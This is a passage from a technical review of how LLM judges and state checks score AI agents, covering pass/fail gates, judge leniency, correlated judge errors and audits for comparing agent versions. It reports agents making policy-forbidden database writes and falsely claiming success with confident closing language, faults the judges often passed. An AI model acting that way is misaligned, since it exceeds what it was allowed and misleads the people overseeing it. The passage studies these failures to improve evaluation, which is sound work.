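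In practice, judges may instead pass too many answers. Xu and colleagues compared CAP's judge with a person on 100 pass/fail verdicts. The judge and the person agreed on 96, and in the other four the judge passed an answer that the person failed. The judge passed only 17 answers in total, so nearly a quarter of its passes were wrong. It never failed an answer that the person passed, but there were only 13 such answers, so its true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 20%.

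Designers can reduce false zeros by using programs to check requirements where possible. *Claw-Eval* (2026) checks tool calls and logs against 125 rules about forbidden actions, so its safety gate does not depend on a judge's opinion. In a manufacturing task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a simulated cutting path must pass a collision check before it can earn credit for the shape of the part. Programs can also produce false zeros. For example, a simple keyword rule might give zero to an agent that used a prohibited word only to explain a refusal.

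When a mandatory criterion requires judgment, a second judge can confirm a failure before the score drops to zero. This reduces false zeros but misses more real failures, the opposite of requiring both judges to pass a run. Suppose there are five mandatory criteria and two independent judges, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing any one criterion. Requiring confirmation cuts the chance of wrongly giving a run a zero from 23% to about 1%. But if each judge misses 20% of real failures, the pair will miss 36%.

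### What a zero throws away

A hard zero also gives a nearly finished run the same score as a useless one. In Bank-World's multi-turn tasks, 413 of 800 attempts scored zero, 319 got full marks and only 68 fell in between. CAP's human participants usually failed because they left out one requirement in a long task, not because they couldn't carry out the steps.

A score of zero is most justified when one fault makes the whole result unusable. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognize the real problem in a professional situation, though it is not mainly a test of agents. One task asks for a performance plan for an engineer who has previously sued an employer. Maloo argues that a single goal based on colleagues' feedback could undermine the plan in court, so the quality of the other goals doesn't make up for it.

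A KWBench response scores zero if it fails any of five mandatory criteria. Otherwise it gets 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for meeting ten further criteria. Responses that scored zero still met about half of the further criteria. If the 0.40 were divided equally among the mandatory criteria, a response that met four of them and half of the further criteria would get 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62, which is above a pass mark of 0.6.

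Some designs lower the score without automatically setting it to zero. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks agents' trajectories and caps the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical test, so a critical score of 0.4 limits the total to 0.4. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean, which falls sharply when one component score is very low. It also caps the result just below the review threshold if the agent breaks a blocking rule.

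Applied separately to the run that scored 0.9 for quality and 0 on the mandatory check, these rules give:

| Rule | Score | Passes 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.63 | Yes |
| Cap just below the pass mark, here 0.55 | 0.55 | No |
| Geometric mean, with 0.01 in place of 0 | 0.23 | No |
| Cap at the lowest critical score | 0 | No |
| Hard zero | 0 | No |

Capping a run's score just below the pass mark when it fails a requirement keeps it from passing while still separating it from a run that scored 0.20. The cap doesn't distinguish between runs that would have scored 0.60 and 0.95. Publishing the score before the cap and the failed requirement next to the final result preserves that difference, as long as readers don't treat the uncapped score as a pass.

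### Choosing the threshold

Designers usually set these limits by hand, and small differences can have large effects. In WeaveBench, if the judge quotes a fake and reports a confidence of 0.85, the score drops to zero. At 0.84, the same fake would lower the average of the eight dimensions by at most 0.125 if it affected only the rating for authentic evidence. The confidence is the judge's own estimate, so 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of such accusations are correct.

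A yes-or-no gate has no numerical threshold, but someone still has to decide which criteria are mandatory. CAP leaves that choice to the model that writes the tree. Maloo ties each mandatory criterion to a specific failure with a practical consequence, which at least gives reviewers something to dispute. *Beyond AI Literacy* suggests reserving automatic failure for safety and integrity problems and scoring ordinary errors as usual.

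That review found no study comparing gates with weighted totals for workplace placement, and most of the agent benchmarks here likewise justify their gates by argument rather than by testing them against expert decisions. An evaluator who has saved the verdict on each criterion can run such a test without new judging, by recalculating the scores with different gates and thresholds and comparing the results with the runs that experts would accept. As with fitted weights, the final choice needs to be tested on runs that weren't used to make it.

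## When judges and records of the agent's actions disagree

A transcript can make an agent look successful even when the database shows that it did the wrong thing. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how often verdicts from these two kinds of evidence conflict. The study used 2,160 customer-service conversations, or episodes, from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to read and change a company's records. A written policy defines which changes the agent may make.

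In one episode, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy forbids this, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. An LLM judge that reads the transcript passes the episode, but the episode fails when its final database is compared with the correct one.

### Four evaluators of the same episodes

Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times under four set-ups, one without safeguards and three with added checks before a database write (a change to the records). Four evaluators then scored every episode:

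| Evaluator | What it uses |
|---|---|
| State-based scoring | The correct final database and a list of required actions |
| Judge | The transcript and tool calls |
| Judge with policy | The transcript, tool calls and policy document |
| Write rule | Whether the task called for a write, and whether one occurred |

Both judges ran on GPT-4.1 mini and read each episode twice, and a split verdict counted as a pass. The write rule uses no language model. It fails an episode if the agent made a write when the task called for none, or made none when the task called for one.

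Im and a colleague also labeled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's answers. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. Before they resolved their differences, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 on the request, 0.48 on the database decision and only 0.31 on the policy, so conclusions about policy compliance are the least secure.

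### Repeatable but not valid

Over all 2,160 episodes, the judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with state-based scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge's consistency therefore did not mean that it measured the right thing.

This judge was repeatable partly because it passed nearly every episode. The published counts imply that it passed 95.6% of episodes, while state-based scoring passed 53.4%. With a pass rate that high, two of the judge's readings of the same episode would match about 90% of the time by chance. Kappa between the judge and state-based scoring works out at only 0.07, so their agreement was barely better than chance.

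The disagreements fall mostly into two groups:

| State-based scoring | Judge | Write rule | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 52.6% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 23.0% |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 20.1% |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 2.7% |
| Other combinations | | | 1.6% |

In the 23.0% group, the agent made a write when the task called for one, or correctly made none, but the outcome didn't match the answer key. It might have changed the wrong item, for example. In the 20.1% group, the agent made a forbidden write or left out a required one. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that state-based scoring failed, but failed only 17 that state-based scoring passed.

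By a rough estimate from these figures, adding the write rule as a second evaluator, so that an episode had to pass both it and the judge, would raise agreement with state-based scoring from 56.2% to about 76%. But the rule alone reaches 76.1%, so the judge would add almost nothing. This comparison favors the rule because it and state-based scoring both use the benchmark's answer key.

### Eleven forbidden writes

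In 11 of the 120 labeled episodes, the agent made a write that the task did not call for and that the two people agreed was wrong. In the main experiment, which shortened long transcripts, the judge passed all 11 with or without the policy. Im then repeated the test with full transcripts and stronger models. The last column counts mistakes on the 55 episodes that people considered correct in all three respects.

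| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 |
| State-based scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also failed most of the correct episodes. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. The sample is also small, so passing 6 of 11 episodes is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 23% to 83%.

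The write rule's perfect result follows from how the study defined the group. An episode counted as a forbidden write only if the task called for no write and the agent made one, and the rule fails every such episode. A fairer test uses all 53 episodes in which people thought the write decision was wrong for any reason. State-based scoring caught 40 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, the rule caught 24, and GPT-4.1 mini caught 6. Most of the rule's misses were writes that the task called for but that had the wrong content or timing.

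Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a write is correct. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for simple requests, but an airline may allow a cancellation on one fare and forbid it on another. Someone would then have to work out much of the correct answer before applying the rule.

Im estimates how common forbidden writes are from a different sample, the 540 episodes without safeguards. The rule flagged forbidden writes in 60 of them (11.1%). These were 58 of the 300 airline episodes but only 2 of the 240 retail episodes, probably because more of the airline tasks require the agent to refuse. People did not confirm every flagged case.

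### When the state-based score is wrong

State-based scoring was the closest of the four to human judgment. Weighting the 120 labels to represent all 2,160 episodes, Im estimates that it agrees with people about whether the agent handled the request correctly in 81.8% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the write rule and 58.4% for the judge. Passing every episode would match human judgment in 56.8%.

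State-based scoring wrongly passed 7.0% of all episodes and wrongly failed 11.2%. People approved about 57% of episodes, so it failed roughly one in five of the episodes they approved. Some of these disagreements could be errors in the human labels.

For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 112 runs from tau2-bench's retail tasks. They disagreed with the official verdict on 11, of which 8 were false rejections and 3 false acceptances. In one false acceptance, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a person without processing the returns. The run passed because the database state the benchmark expected was also unchanged, and no check required the returns.

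In one false rejection, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the benchmark fails the run because the reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the canceled reservations.

*Soteria* (2026) describes another run with the same two reservations and comes to the opposite conclusion. The official evaluator gave full credit, but the agent had upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. *Soteria* calls the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe it as requested by the customer, and report that their agent took all five expected actions. Neither a judge nor a database comparison can settle this disagreement about what the policy allows.

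The final database also shows little about how the agent reached that state. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined runs that tau2-bench had passed and looked for writes the agent made without first retrieving required information. With a standard agent, these made up 25.4% of airline writes and 47.6% of retail writes. Many of them may have been correct, but the agent had not done the checks needed to know that.

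### Faults that leave no trace in the evidence

Suppose two runs produce the same final reply, but in one of them the agent skipped a required check. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell the runs apart, because the text is identical. A second judge that reads the same text cannot either, even if it is a much better model.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated refund desk. A scripted agent produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty ones, each made by adding one fault to a correct run. There were six types of fault, with 50 runs each. Four types (200 runs), including skipping the eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount, left the final reply unchanged.

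A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that read only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For this judge, Δ was zero on all four types. When Mohammadi repeated the test on newer software, the share of faults flagged fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was still zero. The drop doesn't mean the judge became worse at detecting faults, because it had shown no ability to detect them in the first test.

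Mohammadi then varied what the judge read and what the prompt asked it to do. The results for the same four types of fault were:

| Judge reads | Instruction | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | About 0 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 |

The judge could not detect any of these faults without seeing the agent's steps, and it needed the right instruction to detect all of them. In the main experiment, the judge that checked each step flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Because there were only 100 correct runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

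The same judge was poor at checking the reply. Another type of fault added an invented promise to the reply, such as a replacement already on its way, and the judge caught only 9 of 50. A majority vote over three runs did not help. It missed 42 of the 50 faults, including 32 that none of the runs had flagged.

Adding different evidence helps only if it reveals faults the judge misses. Mohammadi also wrote a program that checks the agent's actions against eight rules. It caught every fault of four types but none of the invented promises, because none of the rules apply to the reply. Adding it to the step-checking judge would raise the number of faults caught from 257 to 259 out of 300. Comparing each claim in the reply with the tool results would target the faults still missed, but Mohammadi did not test this.

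The near-perfect results also depend on artificial faults. In 60 runs where a language model controlled the agent, the rules and an outcome check found 13 failures. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those and also flagged 4 of the other 47 runs.

Incomplete evidence can cause false rejections too. In Im's study, one safeguard was a model that checked each planned write before the agent made it. This model received only recent messages, each cut to 800 characters. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the model rejected a valid change five times. The agent never made the change, but the LLM judge still passed the episode.

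### Evidence that judges have but don't use

Missing evidence explains only some of the judges' errors. As a judge, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes even when it had the full transcript, the tool calls and the policy. Judges can make the same mistake because they misread the same evidence.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in 9,876 tau2-bench trajectories. A false success occurs when an agent says it has finished a task but the database shows otherwise. The study measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a false success a higher suspicion score than a genuine success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five judges and five ways of prompting them, no combination exceeded 0.65. The judges relied heavily on confident closing language.

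A much simpler detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The text therefore contained useful clues that the judges missed. A second evaluator can add information if it works differently from the first, although a detector trained on one benchmark's wording may do worse on others.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several judges could make up for each other's mistakes. Five models planned tool calls for 3,808 artificial business tasks, each in an easy, medium and hard version. A program compared each plan with a correct one and scored its choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request it covered. Six judges scored the same plans, with and without seeing the correct one. The study measured how closely the judges' scores matched the program's, with 100% meaning a perfect match.

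On hard tasks without the correct plan, the judges performed almost equally, ranging from 77.9% for GPT-OSS-20B to 79.7% for GPT-5.4 when averaged over the five planning models. Combining all six judges gave 79.5%, no better than the best judge alone. The results varied much more with the model that wrote the plans, from about 70% for the weakest to 84% for the strongest.

Any two judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time when they did not have the correct plan, but only 79.1% of the time when they did. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which made full marks the default when no correct plan was available. Changing the default to half marks improved the results on hard tasks by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planning models, but by at most 1 point for the other three. So at least part of the shared error came from the instructions, and another judge with the same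 prompt would probably repeat it.

Giving the judges extra evidence did not always help. Showing them the correct plan lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's result by 3.9 points on average and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. In a separate test on plans from one model, Gemini did no better on medium and hard tasks when shown the correct plan than when shown one from an unrelated task. It seems to have marked down plans for looking different from the correct one, even when they would have worked.

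The program isn't a perfect standard either. It agreed with a human reviewer on 92.7% of scores overall, but on only 82.5% of scores for tool inputs, where it penalized harmless extras.

### Different models can fail in opposite directions

Judges that read the same evidence can make different mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 trajectories from agents operating Android phones and had people label each one a success or a failure. They tested six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

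For two of the models, they then looked at the trajectories that at least four of five methods got wrong:

| | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 18 | 71 | 17 |
| False rejections | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 48 | 78 | 22 |

GPT-5 mini was mostly too strict. It often relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. Qwen was mostly too lenient and tended to accept unfinished work or overlook a condition such as finding the nearest parking lot.

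These results support adding a second judge more than the tool-calling results do, but the benefit depends on which judge comes first. GPT-5 mini did not share 54 of Qwen's 71 persistent false acceptances, so also requiring GPT-5 mini's approval could remove many of them. Adding Qwen to GPT-5 mini would help much less, because Qwen shared 17 of GPT-5 mini's 18 persistent false acceptances. Requiring both judges to approve would also keep GPT-5 mini's false rejections.

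Some mistakes came from changes that no screenshot showed. A different model can't fix those, but a program that inspects the phone's state might. On tasks from AndroidWorld, one of the benchmarks in the study, the built-in state checker matched human labels 94.6% of the time, and a GPT-5 mini judge matched them 92.2% of the time. That gap is far smaller than the one in Im's study, so a judge that reads a run's record isn't always a poor substitute for checking the final state.

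### Giving each kind of evidence its own job

An evaluator can use a judge and a database check each for what it measures best, instead of averaging their verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues do this in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Programs check facts, such as whether the agent created a file or updated a record. A judge scores only what programs can't reliably check, such as how well the agent communicated. The judge can't overrule a failed check, so the checks work like the mandatory requirements in the previous section.

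Across 420 runs by six models, the final verdict matched the experts' in 401, or 95.5%. All 19 mistakes were false rejections. The experts marked only 55 runs as failures, so the true rate of false acceptances could still be about 6%. The tasks also differ from those in tau2-bench, so the higher agreement may come partly from easier cases.

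## When a fixed judge compares two versions of an agent

Teams that build agents often use an LLM judge to decide whether to release a new version. The judge scores the old and new versions on the same tasks, and the team releases the new one if it scores higher. When the judge and its prompt stay fixed, an error that shifts both scores equally does not change the gap between them. But the comparison can still be wrong if the judge makes different mistakes on the two versions' work.

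Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often this happens, using public agent runs with known outcomes:

| Benchmark | Runs | Reference outcome | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35 coding-agent submissions, each tried on 250 software issues | The repository's tests | 3, plus partial results from a fourth |
| tau-bench | 2 customer-service agents, four attempts at each of 155 tasks | Final database state | 4 |
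| AgentRewardBench | 1,106 trajectories from 4 web agents | Expert labels | 15 existing evaluators |

The 35 coding submissions all use the same agent software, mini-SWE-agent, but differ in the model, the settings or the software release. Before collecting any verdicts on them, Li picked 20 pairs in which one version followed another, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges read the issue and the patch (the agent's change to the code) and decided, without running the code, whether the patch resolved the issue.

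Li planned to use four judges, but a provider outage stopped Claude Opus 5.5 after 87.5% of its coding verdicts. The main coding results therefore come from the other three judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li made this change before reading any coding verdicts. Three judges and 20 pairs give 60 comparisons.

### How a judge can reverse a gap

A pass/fail judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful runs it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs it passes. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, measures how well the judge separates the two groups. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes successful and failed runs equally often has a J of 0.

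If an agent's true success rate is p, the judge's pass rate is

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + J × p

Suppose first that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both versions. When the team subtracts the old pass rate from the new one, FPR cancels and the result is J_old × (p_new − p_old). The judged gap has the right sign but is too small. With a J of 0.5, a true improvement of 10 points looks like 5.

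If the judge's rates change, the new version's pass rate also moves by

δ = (TPR_new − TPR_old) × p_new + (FPR_new − FPR_old) × (1 − p_new)

The judged gap is therefore

judged gap = J_old × true gap + δ

and subtracting the true gap gives the error:

error = δ − (1 − J_old) × true gap

The second term is the shrinkage, and δ is the version-dependent part. Only δ can reverse the result, which happens when δ has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude than the shrunken gap. The result is easiest to reverse when the two versions are close, because a small δ is enough.

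In this invented example, the new version is worse, but its failures are more convincing:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 64% | 60% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| J | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Judge's pass rate | 72% | 76% |

The true gap is −4 points, which the judge would shrink to −2 if its error rates stayed the same. But δ adds 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 points, so the judged gap is +4 and the team releases the worse version. Testing on more tasks would not help, because it only makes a biased estimate more precise, as Schultzberg notes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026).

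### Twenty upgrades of a coding agent

Li found a detectable version-dependent component in the judge's error in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In simulations of a judge whose errors depended on the task and outcome but not on the agent, such a component was detected about 1% of the time. The component averaged 6.8 points in the new version's favor. Shrinkage offset part of it, so the judged gap was too favorable to the new version by 2.8 points on average. The typical error in the gap, ignoring direction, was 3.8 points, and the largest was 11.6.

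The errors favor upgrades because all three judges were more likely to pass a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent. GPT-6 Sol passed 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, and the other two judges varied even more. When Li compared failed patches for the same issues, the judges still passed those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often, so the agents failing on different issues does not fully explain the gap. Eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, later showed the same pattern on the same 250 issues.

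The reason is unclear, but stronger agents may write more plausible wrong patches. Persuasive closing messages, which may have misled the judges in Advani's study, cannot be the cause here because the judges saw only the patch. Li also ran a randomized test that added the agent's final message, and the average false positive rate changed by −1.5 to +0.6 points, depending on the judge.

To see how these errors affect releases, Li calculated a 95% interval for each gap, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the tests. A team would normally declare an upgrade if the whole interval is above zero. By that rule, the judges' verdicts supported eight upgrades that the test results did not, and failed to support three that the test results did.

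Five of the eight came from two version changes. All three judges estimated the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 at 10 to 16 points, while the tests measured 4.0 (interval −1.2 to +8.9). Requiring unanimity among the judges would not have prevented that mistake. The other change gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 new agent software and a higher effort setting. The tests measured a change of −0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini reported +8.0 and GPT-6 Sol +9.6.

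The eight releases were not necessarily bad, since the tests also favored the new version in six of them, though not by enough to rule out chance. None of the 60 comparisons produced a confident reversal. The simulated judge would have disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of comparisons, mainly because shrinkage hides real improvements. The version-dependent errors therefore did not make wrong decisions more common overall, but they led judges to support upgrades without enough evidence.

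A judge can have this problem even when its overall ranking is good. Each judge's ranking of the 35 agents was close to the tests' ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found the same contrast with 25 agent configurations on tau2-bench. Its main judge's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark's own scores. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for wider gaps.

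Some of those close calls may come from noise in the reference itself. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified and found that 39 were too close to call, even with test results for all 500 issues.

### Whether the tests are right

Li's results also depend on the tests, which can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one. To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 patches with access to the maintainers' fix. It disagreed with the test result for 23% of the patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and for 49% of the patches that passed the tests but that most judges rejected. Some of the errors Li attributes to the judges may therefore be errors in the tests.

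That would explain the main pattern only if the tests wrongly failed more patches from stronger agents, and GPT-5.5 found no sign of this. But GPT-5.5 may miss the same problems the judges miss. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labeled any.

Readers also can't fully check how the study was done. Li registered the hypotheses and version pairs in advance, but in a private repository without an independent timestamp, and the code and individual verdicts are private too. The loss of Claude Opus 5.5 probably matters less. On the coding runs it did judge, it showed a detectable version-dependent component in 7 of the 20 pairs, and its release decisions differed from those based on the tests in 6.

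### Reusing the old version's calibration

A team that has labeled the old version's runs knows the judge's TPR and FPR on them. It might use those rates to correct the new version's score, which avoids labeling any new runs. Rearranging the formula for the judge's pass rate gives

p = (q − FPR) / J

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to recover a model's accuracy from a judge's verdicts. It works if the calibration runs are representative of the runs being judged, which may not be true if the calibration runs come from an older version of the agent.

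In the example above, correcting the new version's 76% pass rate with the old version's rates gives (0.76 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 72%, while the true rate is 60%. This raises the apparent improvement from 4 points to 8, although the new version is actually 4 points worse. The correction removes the shrinkage but increases the error from 8 points to δ / J_old = 0.06 / 0.50, or 12 points.

In Li's coding data, the correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' median J values were 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by them multiplied δ by roughly three to five. In 35% of comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to the nearest possible value.

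Part of the increase is ordinary sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. The average error rose by a factor of 1.7 with the simulated judge, compared with about 5 in the real data. The increase also varies between judges. Claude Opus 5.5's error, measured on partial data, rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a more extreme case from outside agent evaluation. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a Mistral judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same calibration data widened that gap to 33 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

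Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against shared calibration, but a small one does not make it safe. If TPR and FPR both rise by 0.05, J stays the same, but the judge's pass rate rises by 5 points. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but shared calibration still turned a true gap of +0.3 points into an estimated gap of −8.9.

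Some teams also keep a fixed set of labeled outputs and have the judge rescore it from time to time. This can reveal that the judge has changed, but not that it makes new mistakes when scoring a new version of the agent, because the set contains none of that version's outputs.

### Judges that err in opposite directions

Averaging the gaps reported by two judges can cancel opposite errors, as with SLS-Bench's strict and lenient judges. In the earlier example, the judge reported +4 when the true gap was −4. Suppose a second judge has the same J on the old version but a δ of −6 points, so it reports −8. The average is −2, which has the right sign but is only half the true size, because averaging doesn't remove the shrinkage.

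Li's customer-service data come close to this case, although the two agents are built on rival models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and are not successive versions. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the database results. Three judges also rated it lower but exaggerated the gap, at 11.3 to 21.1 points. Another judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher, with an interval well above zero.

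A rule about tool calls probably explains this reversal. The companies' policies forbid an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Every Claude conversation broke this rule, but only 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations did. GPT-6 Sol failed 350 successful Claude conversations and cited the rule in 32% of them, but it never cited the rule when it failed successful GPT-4o conversations. The database score ignores the rule, while the judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol may therefore have been applying a stricter standard correctly, and the team has to decide which standard it wants before it can call either result wrong.

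With four judges, a vote can end in a tie. This happened in 27% of conversations, and the result depended on how Li counted them:

| Merge rule | Error in the airline gap | Error in the retail gap | Detectable difference in how the panel treats the two agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count as rejections | 2.7 points | 0.5 points | No |
| Average the judges' probabilities | 1.1 points | 0.7 points | Yes |
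| Ties count as acceptances | Not reported | 8.3 points | Yes |

All three rules led to the same decision as the database results in both domains, including retail, where GPT-6 Sol had reversed it. But accepting ties nearly doubled the apparent retail gap.

The tie rule matters because the judges split on 31% of Claude's conversations and 23% of GPT-4o's. Switching from rejecting ties to accepting them raises each agent's pass rate by its share of ties, so the gap moves 8 points in Claude's favor even though no judge has changed a verdict.

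With two judges, every disagreement is a tie. Counting ties as rejections means both judges must pass a run, and counting them as acceptances means either judge can pass it alone. A team comparing two versions of an agent can therefore check how much its result depends on the tie rule by comparing how often the judges disagree on each version.

Rejecting ties also means that a larger panel can need more votes to pass than to fail. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) shows that under this rule, changing one vote can alter the result only if the panel is tied or has the narrowest possible majority for passing. On a panel of four, one judge's mistake can overturn a 3–1 pass but not a 3–1 fail, because a 2–2 tie fails.

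Rejecting ties worked here, but Li tried these merge rules after seeing the tau-bench results, so this is weak evidence that it would work with other judges or agents.

### Judges that err in the same direction

On the coding tasks, all three judges were too lenient with stronger agents' failures, so there was much less to cancel:

| Judge or merge rule | Average error in the judged gap |
|---|---|
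| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points |
| Majority of the three | 4.3 points |
| Average of their probabilities | 3.0 points |

The majority vote did worse than the average single judge, at 3.8 points. It still had a detectable version-dependent component in 11 of the 20 pairs, and its release decisions differed from those of the tests in three of them. Averaging the probabilities did better than the vote, but only about as well as GPT-5 mini alone. Fitted weights could favor the better judges but would not remove their shared error.

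Bodhwani and colleagues got a similar result when they averaged four judges. The average preferred the worse agent in 27 of 87 close pairs, the same number as the best single judge, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Declining to choose when the gap between the two agents' judged scores was within sampling noise cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found that different judges tend to disagree with people on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges did not beat the best single judge.

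Shared errors also make a panel's result look more certain than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, two judges with that correlation would count as about 1.7. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

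### Auditing both versions

Li recommends a paired audit, which checks the two versions' current outputs against a reference:

1. Pick tasks at random from the benchmark.
2. Get the reference outcome for both versions on each task, by running tests or asking an expert.
3. Calculate the true gap on those tasks.
4. Use the judge's verdicts on all the tasks to adjust the estimate.

The last step uses a method called PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference:

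estimate = true gap on audited tasks + λ × (judged gap on all tasks − judged gap on audited tasks)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the reference outcomes. Suppose the true gap on 80 audited tasks is −3 points, while the judge's verdicts give a gap of +6 on those tasks and +4 on all 250. The audited tasks seem to favor the new version slightly more than the rest do. With a λ of 0.2, the estimate is −3 + 0.2 × (4 − 6) = −3.4. The judge's bias affects both judged gaps and cancels on average because the audited tasks are a random sample, even if the bias differs between the two versions.

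The judge adds little precision, however. With 80 audited coding tasks, the 95% interval averaged 14.9 points wide using the tests alone and 14.2 using the tests and the judge, which is 5% narrower. By a rough calculation, labeling five or six more tasks would have had the same effect. Giving the judge full weight, with λ fixed at 1, widened the interval to 19.8 points. Concentrating the audit on tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts did not help either.

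The saving is small because successive versions mostly solve and fail the same tasks. Only the tasks with different outcomes affect the gap, and the judges were worse at separating successes from failures on those tasks. Using more judges helps somewhat. In the best case, one judge's verdicts helped as much as having about 8% more labels, and averaging three judges' verdicts helped as much as having about 14% more.

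An audit of this size still can't show which version is better in most close releases. Its 14.2-point interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, and half of Li's version pairs differ by less than 5 points. Li estimates how many labeled tasks a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap if the two versions have different outcomes on a quarter of tasks. On a 300-task benchmark, the team would need 217 without a judge and 202 with a fairly good one. To show that the gap also holds for future tasks, it would need 778 without a judge and 613 with one, more than the benchmark contains.

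If tests take few resources to run, it may be better to run them on every solution. Shu had seven judges assess solutions to short programming problems, then ran a fifth of each problem's tests when the vote was 4–3. This raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6% while testing only 16% of the solutions. Running the same fifth of the tests on every solution, without judges, gave 87.6% accuracy. The comparison favors the tests, because they came from the same suite that defined the correct answers.

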